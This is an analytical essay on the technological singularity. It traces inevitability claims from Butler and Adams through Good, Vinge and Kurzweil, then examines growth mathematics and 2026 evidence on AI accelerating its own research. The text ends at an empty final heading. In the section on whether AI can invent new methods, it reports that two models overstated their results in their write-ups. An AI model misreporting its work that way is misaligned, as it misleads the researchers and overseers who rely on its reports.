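# The Singularity Narrative and Claims That AI's Endpoint Is Inevitable

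## What is the singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a theory stops giving usable answers. Writers on technology adopted it in the second half of the twentieth century. It is still the best-known name for a broader view of AI, which can be called *endpoint framing*, that sees AI as moving towards one decisive threshold dividing history into before and after. Many people who adopt this framing also make an *inevitability claim*, that the threshold will come whatever people, firms or governments decide. A person can accept the framing and reject the claim, but people often treat an argument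 for one as an argument for the other.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare the definitions companies use. OpenAI's covers autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Google's covers AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft says AGI is usually understood to mean matching human performance at all tasks. A system that could do most paid office work but failed at a few things any adult manages might meet OpenAI's definition but not the one Microsoft describes. None of the three specifies whether the human in the comparison is the best available, an average one or someone picked at random. Fletcher and Khan also discuss a fourth definition, from leaked documents, in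 which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Contract terms therefore depend on whether AGI has been reached, which gives both firms a commercial interest in when anyone declares it.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They place AGI at roughly the ability of the median person. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They treat intelligence as a continuum, so both thresholds are conventions. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

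Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. This loop might produce runaway growth in machine ability, called an intelligence explosion, but it can also run without one. Genewein and colleagues think a mild form of recursive self-improvement, in which models generate training data for their successors, is plausibly already under way. They leave open how far it will go.

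"Singularity" has at least three meanings. The first is the culmination of accelerating change, in which technology improves faster and faster until the pace overwhelms human affairs. The second is a horizon beyond which prediction fails because minds greater than ours are making the decisions. The third is the intelligence explosion. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, mentions that the researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine overlapping theories.

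These meanings fit together less well than their shared name suggests. Coal and steam could accelerate history without any thinking machine. An intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow progress. A forecaster who draws a smooth curve through the singularity and describes life after it has given up the idea of a horizon that nobody can see past.

Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth contains a real singularity, though people commonly use the word for any very rapid take-off. If ability *x* grows in proportion to itself, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, growth is exponential, and *x* doubles at a fixed interval but stays finite at every date. If better machines also raise the rate of growth, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², growth is hyperbolic. Starting from *x*₀, the solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀). Each doubling takes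 half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite systems friction usually slows growth long before it could become infinite.

### Four claims

Someone who speaks of the coming singularity may mean that it is possible, near, inevitable or good, and each claim needs a different kind of support. Whether it is possible is a question for computer science and the philosophy of mind, while whether it is near requires a forecast. The claim that it is inevitable is largely a claim about people, that nobody who could stop it will do so. Whether it is good depends on values as well as facts. People also accept some of these claims while rejecting others. For example, a campaigner for a ban on superintelligence usually thinks it is possible,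 near and bad, but has to deny that it is inevitable, because otherwise the campaign would have no purpose.

A single sentence can run together the claims that superhuman AI is possible and that it is inevitable: "Nothing in physics forbids a machine cleverer than us, so someone is going to build one, and the only question left is who." Many skeptics would grant the first clause, which is only about possibility. The step to "someone is going to build one" relies on unstated premises: that someone will want to build the machine, will find the money and the method, and will meet no obstacle strong enough to stop them. The conclusion also leaves out the choice of whether to build it at all. The premises may be true, but they need an argument, and the older texts differ a good deal in whether they supply one.

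### Butler, Adams and von Neumann

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius", that applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years in print, to machinery. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler (1863) proposed that people were creating their own successors. He argued that machines developed according to their usefulness to humans, much as plants and animals developed through natural selection. Each generation of inventors gave machines more self-regulating power, which would be to them what intellect had been to humanity. Machines would eventually treat people as people treat horses and dogs, well on the whole, because they would still need people for repairs and reproduction. Butler gave no date for this outcome, but he called it "simply a question of time" and said no philosophic mind could doubt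 it.

The letter is partly a joke (Butler finds a vestigial organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe), but its ending anticipates many later arguments. Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves humanity's servitude has already begun. Readers are left to choose between destroying all machines and conceding defeat, with no option to keep some machines and forbid others.

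The American historian Henry Adams based his forecast on arithmetic rather than biology. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, Adams (1904) used coal as the measure of progress and estimated that the power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was close enough. From this he predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities unimaginable to earlier minds. He expected the change to happen to people, and the chapter mentions no thinking machines. It is still bleak about choice, warning that "resistance to superior mass is futile and fatal."

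Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) tried to give exact dates. He divided the past into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is a little over 17, so an electric phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17 is about four, so a final "ethereal" phase would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase had lasted a century longer, the last phase would run until about 2025.

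Fisher and Severini write that Adams expected technological progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by or before 2025, but this combines two separate passages in the original. The straight line describes the whole twentieth century on a graph of successive squares. The year 2025 is a fallback date for the end of the final phase, which Adams's main calculation put in 1921. He was also unsure that the end would be explosive. He allowed that it might bring control of cosmic forces, or "an indefinitely long stationary period" in which the current of thought stopped.

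The dates deserve little weight, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. He knew the scheme was loose, and in the earlier chapter he had said of his formula of squares that any other "would do as well". Karl Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, notes that some critics doubt he meant the later work seriously. The lasting part was the method of finding a doubling time, extending it and reading off a date for the transformation of humanity.

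The word "singularity" is traced to the mathematician John von Neumann through his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In a tribute published in 1958, after von Neumann's death, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. That sentence is the only evidence of what von Neumann said. It describes only how progress seemed, with no date and no mechanism beyond acceleration.

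### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of a machine that improves itself came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) grew out of talks he began giving in October 1962. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

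The machine Good predicted did not arrive by his date, but his argument does not depend on when it arrives. The weak step is his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine can design a better one, the new machine may be only slightly better, and designing it may take a long time. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 percent more capable, the next gains 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would keep improving but never become more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. An explosion requires each gain to make the next one at least comparably easy to get. Whether that happens is an empirical question that Good's definition does not settle.

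Good also did not claim strict inevitability. His forecast was a probability, and he presented as certain only what would follow if the first machine existed. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, went further. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and his short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 is the earliest example in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. The piece compares the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition that nobody can see through. Vinge had met this problem when writing fiction. He wrote that a realistic story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He later distinguished his idea of the singularity, which is caused by the creation of something smarter than people, from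 von Neumann's, in which progress itself becomes too advanced to follow.

A decade later, Vinge turned the idea into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based the date mainly on hardware's steady improvement.

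Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in Vinge's paper that they think set the pattern for later writers. These are the constant acceleration of technology, Good's intelligence explosion, and competition. Competition was new in Vinge's account, and his claim of inevitability rests on it. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each step in automation brings such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

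That is an argument, which is more than the one-sentence slide offers, but it is short. The only prohibition Vinge mentions is fictional, the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he examines no real case in which governments tried to restrain a technology. His wording also becomes more certain as the paper goes on. He begins with an "if" and takes seriously the chance that it fails. Single neurons might have far more computing power than most people believed, in which case the machines of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come. A few pages later he drops the condition and calls the singularity's coming "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology. He then softens the claim again, comparing humanity to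 people who start an avalanche and can at least choose where to push.

In notes for his 2010 talk *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge kept the same range of dates, which ends four years from now, and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. This is a weaker claim because it allows that a catastrophe could prevent the singularity.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, argued that a law of history would bring about the singularity, rather than the rivalry between nations and firms that Vinge had described. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, by which he means a merger of human and machine intelligence, by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases his argument on a "law of accelerating returns", under which each technology levels off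 but its successors take over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini recount that he traces this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and projects it forward to a time when intelligence has spread from Earth and saturated the universe. He has called the singularity our "destiny", and critics have accused him of making a religious argument.

Kurzweil's version is the most confident of the series and the furthest from Vinge's. He describes what comes after the singularity at length, so he cannot mean a horizon that we are unable to see past. Human choice also matters less in his account than in any of the others. Vinge attributes the singularity to competition between people, who might conceivably stop competing, whereas Kurzweil derives it from a tendency that he finds in matter long before people existed.

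### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini sort participants in the modern debate by their assumptions about history and technology. *Transformationalists* hold that AI development could soon produce AGI and so change society. *Skeptics* doubt that AI can or will do this. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the transformation as certain. Fisher and Severini also put Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft in this group. Weak transformationalists think it is likely. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that a posthuman future depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He expected both conditions to hold but said neither was guaranteed.

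Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the model. The physicist Theodore Modis, for instance, looks at much of the same history as Kurzweil but fits it with curves that level off. Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasting altogether. Some of them, like the philosopher John Searle, doubt that a non-biological mind is possible. Others think long-range prediction is too uncertain to be worth much. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

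"Strong" therefore means different things in the two camps. A strong transformationalist is sure what will happen, while a strong skeptic like Acemoglu declines to predict it. Only the strong transformationalist's position depends on the claim that the outcome is inevitable. Bostrom can consider superintelligence probable and dangerous and still think that what people do now will matter.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead we can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They say none of the proposed answers can be scientifically proven. This is fair for the first two questions but less so for the third, because people can measure rates of progress. A decade of measurements should shift a reasonable person's view, even if it proves nothing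 about the century.

Fisher and Severini's most pointed argument concerns Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to persuade influential people that AI might threaten human existence. Bostrom rejected Vinge and Kurzweil's reasoning and instead used surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini reply that singularity thinking was already widespread among the people surveyed. On their reading, the surveys made the old assumptions look scientific, and Bostrom's cautious, probabilistic case still depended on the confident case from Vinge and Kurzweil that he claimed to have left behind.

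In the more recent survey, only 31 percent of those approached replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who attend a conference on AGI probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do, a problem that Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller acknowledged.

Still, the skewed sample shows that the average date may be too early, but not why the respondents believed what they did. They may have reached dates near Kurzweil's for technical reasons of their own, such as the falling price of computation or results in their own laboratories. Fisher and Severini cite no evidence about the respondents' reasoning. They also quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's outlook. That fits poorly with their picture of a field heavily influenced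 by it a few years later. In a broader 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely that the intelligence-explosion argument was broadly correct, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The claim that researchers inherited their assumptions is plausible for the conference-goers in Bostrom's sample but unproven for AI researchers in general.

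### From singularity to AGI and back

By the time Bostrom's book came out, many people who expected transformative AI were already avoiding the word "singularity". Fisher and Severini attribute this partly to the mystical tone of Kurzweil's history. "AGI" sounded like an engineering target. OpenAI used the term in its 2018 charter, and it later appeared in contracts and lawsuits. "Superintelligence", which is close to Good's term, was also used, mostly by people worried about catastrophe.

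As models improved, AGI became harder to use as the name of a future event. Fletcher and Khan cite Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, among those who have speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. Elon Musk has argued in litigation against OpenAI that GPT-4 has reached AGI. If AGI may already exist, it makes a poor endpoint, which is probably one reason why people moved on to talking about superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat AGI as a starting point. They suggest that a series of transformations across science and technology may be a better description than a single step change.

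In 2026 the word "singularity" came back into use, this time to describe something already happening. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, said the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In July Altman announced that it had arrived, though he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description keeps von Neumann's idea of accelerating change but omits the break in history. Vinge had said in 1993 that acceleration without a superhuman mind behind it would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

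## Do the trends in AI point to a singularity?

An exponential curve with no tipping point, which is how Altman described AI progress in July, contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. Whether growth ever reaches one depends on how strongly each gain helps to produce the next. One equation covers the possibilities:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^φ

*A* is the level of whatever is growing, *k* sets the starting pace, and the exponent φ (phi) measures the feedback. If φ is below 1, *A* keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ equals 1, that rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the rate climbs as *A* climbs, and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbolic case worked out earlier, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, has φ = 2.

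Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year. *A* then grows as follows:

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After five years the three versions differ by less than 15 percent, which ordinary measurement error could hide, but after 19 years the fastest is a hundred times the slowest. A short record is therefore poor evidence about the value of φ, even though that value determines whether there is a singularity.

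An exponential curve has no special point. With φ = 1 and *k* = 0.1, *A* grows by about 10.5 percent every year. The apparent bend in its graph depends on the scale, and it moves if the graph covers a longer period. A growing quantity may still pass an important level, such as the level at which a machine can do a researcher's job. But a forecaster who says that this level divides history needs to support the claim with some fact about research or society.

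### The population forecast for November 2026

A forecast with a real singularity in it fell due last month. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, proposed a formula for world population *N* in the year *t*:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. The date was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, but the formula gives about 500 million people for 1650, 1.5 billion for 1900 and 2.4 billion for 1950, all close to demographers' estimates. In the growth equation, φ is about 2. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the feedback by arguing that people work together against nature, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive.

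For a while, world population exceeded the formula's prediction. In 1975 there were about 4.1 billion people, compared with a predicted 3.6 billion. But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year, while the formula implied that it would keep rising, to 2.7 percent by 1990 and 3.7 percent by 2000. Population fell below the formula's prediction in the mid-1990s. The formula predicted 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On the predicted day, there were about 8.3 billion.

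Population growth slowed mainly because women had fewer children, and famine and crowding had little to do with it. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now, as child mortality has fallen, more girls have gone to school and contraception has spread. The formula treated the link between population and growth as fixed, when it depended partly on how people chose to live. The growth rate began to fall about thirty years before the total dropped below the formula's curve, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change very late.

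### Kurzweil against Modis

Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis agree that a single technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then leveling off, but they disagree about whether technology as a whole will slow down in the same way. Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. Kurzweil's best evidence is computing, which moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits without slowing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades.

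Modis fits a single S-curve to the whole sequence of historical milestones and places its steepest part near the end of the twentieth century. On his account, people now in middle age have already lived through the fastest change there will ever be.

His method has done poorly on at least one test. He forecast that internet use would level off near 72 percent of the population, a share that the United States and most of Europe passed long ago. The standard equation for an S-curve is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*L*), where *L* is the ceiling. While *A* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data contain very little information about the ceiling. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids S-curves for this reason. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in early data can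 produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Kurzweil's theory has the opposite weakness. If any flattening can be the gap before the next S-curve, then no flattening is evidence against the theory unless he named the successor in advance. The theory also does not produce a singularity, because S-curves that add up to an exponential have φ = 1. Kurzweil has argued that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but even then every quantity would stay finite at every date. His date of 2045 marks a level he chose on a smooth curve, where he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

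The history of computing so far supports Kurzweil's view that growth will continue. Modis is surely right that some ceiling exists, but nobody can predict from that when growth will slow.

### Harder research and the exponent for AI

Steady progress in computing has required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. It found that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also found that research productivity across the American economy has halved roughly every thirteen years.

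The chip figure can be converted into a rough exponent. Suppose progress depends on both research effort *R* and the level already reached, *A*, so that d*A*/d*t* = *cRA*^θ, where *c* is a constant and θ (theta) is the exponent when effort stays the same. Chips doubled about every two years for four decades, a gain of about a million-fold, and effort had to rise 18-fold to hold that percentage rate steady. Since 18 is about a million to the power of 0.2, 1 − θ is about 0.2 and θ is about 0.8. With a fixed number of researchers, chips would have improved more slowly than exponentially.

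The calculation changes if AI supplies research effort in proportion to *A*^*m*. The overall exponent φ is then θ + *m*, so with θ at 0.8, any *m* above 0.2 is enough for a singularity. Falling research productivity therefore raises the amount AI would have to contribute, but does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chips are one of the more favourable cases. The economy-wide figures imply a much lower θ, so AI would have to contribute correspondingly more.

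Researchers have not agreed on a value of φ for AI research. Genewein and colleagues say the dynamics of recursive self-improvement are poorly understood, and call for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would let researchers predict from early data where the process levels off. For now, the evidence consists of measurements of how fast AI is improving and estimates of how much of that improvement AI itself causes.

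### How fast is AI improving?

The most widely used measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

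*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. When METR first published the trend in 2025, it estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

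A φ above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but so would an increase in *k* while φ stayed at 1. Reinforcement learning, which companies have relied on heavily in the last two years, is a good candidate for what could have raised *k*. It trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. This pattern is consistent with a one-time gain from a better training method. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, though those data end before most of the recent speed-up.

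METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and for people who failed them. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

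The same proportional increase in the time horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would therefore have looked like a leap as models crossed the two-to-30-minute range. But the leading models had passed that range by early 2025, so this effect cannot explain the rapid growth since then.

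Even an infinite time horizon would not imply a singularity, because the horizon can become infinite while ability stays finite. If a system were as likely to finish a month-long project as a day-long one, its measured horizon would have no upper limit, but it might still be no better than a competent, patient person.

The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

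In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with records of how AI performs on real work inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes. Critics have replied that Anthropic may be well ahead of these two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible for anyone.

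Even if Naam's ratios are right, a gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work mainly means a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's current rate. The shape of the trend changes only if performance on real work also improves more slowly than performance on benchmarks. Naam thinks it does, but his OpenAI comparison runs only from June to October, and four months is a very short period for estimating a growth rate.

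### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The direct evidence on feedback comes from inside the companies. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models.

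Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence on whether AI R&D is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. He argues that the results for unreleased models, which are the hardest for anyone else to examine, rule this out.

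Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better models come from better algorithms and more computing power ("compute") for training. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute stays on trend, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise about four to nine times. The required increase grows as the easier ideas run out, and Cotra roughly estimates it at ten times today. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

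Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on what caused it. Suppose that a laboratory's *effective compute* (its computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in the next. Its growth rate has doubled, and between the middle of the first year and the middle of the second its effective compute has risen about thirtyfold. If the higher level caused the faster growth, φ is about 1.2, because 30 to the power of 0.2 is about 2. With φ at 1.2 and growth of a hundredfold a year, effective compute in the equation becomes infinite in about 13 months. If a one-off improvement raised *k* instead, φ is still 1 and effective compute never becomes infinite, even though the two years of data are identical.

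In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, divides that feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him think the first link is much stronger than he had believed. They also persuaded him that a shortage of compute for experiments does not immediately cancel the gain from extra labour, though it might later. He became only a little more confident in the third link. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did, but he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and thinks the evidence could still go either way. Full automation could also make progress two to three times faster without an explosion, and he doubts that society could cope with even that.

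Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. An internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

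The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, *The News International* reported on 29 November. This may not conflict with the October report, because he could have meant progress since October or milder kinds of self-improvement, such as models producing training data. But he gave no figure, and the October report is the better evidence for the period it covers.

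OpenAI is somewhere in between. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cautioned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. This is compatible with Naam's figure of 12 minutes, since a system that succeeds about half the time on tasks of several hours may reach 80 percent only on very short ones.

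Finding a new idea seems to be harder for AI than carrying one out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. The test covered one method and a few models, and it does not contradict the finding that AI saves researchers a great deal of time. It suggests that AI research still depends on people for an important part of the work.

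### Compute, data and experiments

Much of AI's recent growth can be explained without feedback. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual gains of 1.5 times in hardware, 2.5 times in spending on it and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, which gives about 11, and round down. At tenfold a year, effective compute doubles every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure for time horizons. Both numbers are rough, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if time horizons simply rose in proportion to the effective compute companies put in.

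Spending growth looks like the least durable of these three factors. Another decade of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending almost ten-thousandfold. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still raise effective compute about 4.5 times a year, assuming that algorithms kept improving without larger budgets for experiments. The doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.5 months. Hardware also has limits, because as models grow, chips spend more time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

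Training data is a second constraint. Models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text, and models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. Companies can compensate by using compute to generate many answers and keeping the best, or by letting models practise in simulations. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect data shortages to slow progress rather than stop it. Filtering is easiest where software can check the answers, so it may help more in mathematics and programming than in work that depends on judgement.

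They are also not very worried about research getting harder. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, whereas a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work. If effective compute kept growing at its current rate, the company could sustain that increase permanently after little more than a year. But this applies only to the thinking part of research. AI researchers still have to wait for experiments, which grow larger as models do, and they cannot speed up a chemical reaction or the construction of a chip factory.

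Evaluation may be a harder problem. A system that improves itself needs a way to tell which changes are improvements, including in areas where it is already better than any human judge. Genewein and colleagues call this unsolved and think self-improvement could stall or degenerate without a solution. METR found that its staff could use none of the evaluations AI designed, which is direct evidence that the problem remains.

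Genewein and colleagues propose a more speculative limit, which they call the *abstraction barrier*. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and concepts such as universal gravitation. If AI can only recombine human concepts, discovery might slow to the pace of physical experiment. However, OpenAI has used AI to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a solution can break down within a finite time in a version of the equations with an outside force. This is hard to reconcile with a low limit on what recombination can achieve, but the proof was in a field whose concepts people had already defined, so it does not settle whether AI could develop new ones from observation.

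Some of these obstacles may turn out to be minor, and a few years of tenfold growth would be an enormous change even if all of them eventually mattered. The trends show that AI is improving very fast on tasks with checkable answers, and faster than it was before 2025, but they do not establish an endpoint. A singularity would require φ to stay above 1 after the easy gains had gone. This would show up as a doubling time that kept shrinking without faster growth in spending or compute. Even then, the date at which the equation became infinite would not be a forecast of what happens on that date. The population formula also had such a date, and the world's population diverged from the formula three decades before it.

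## Is superintelligent AI inevitable?

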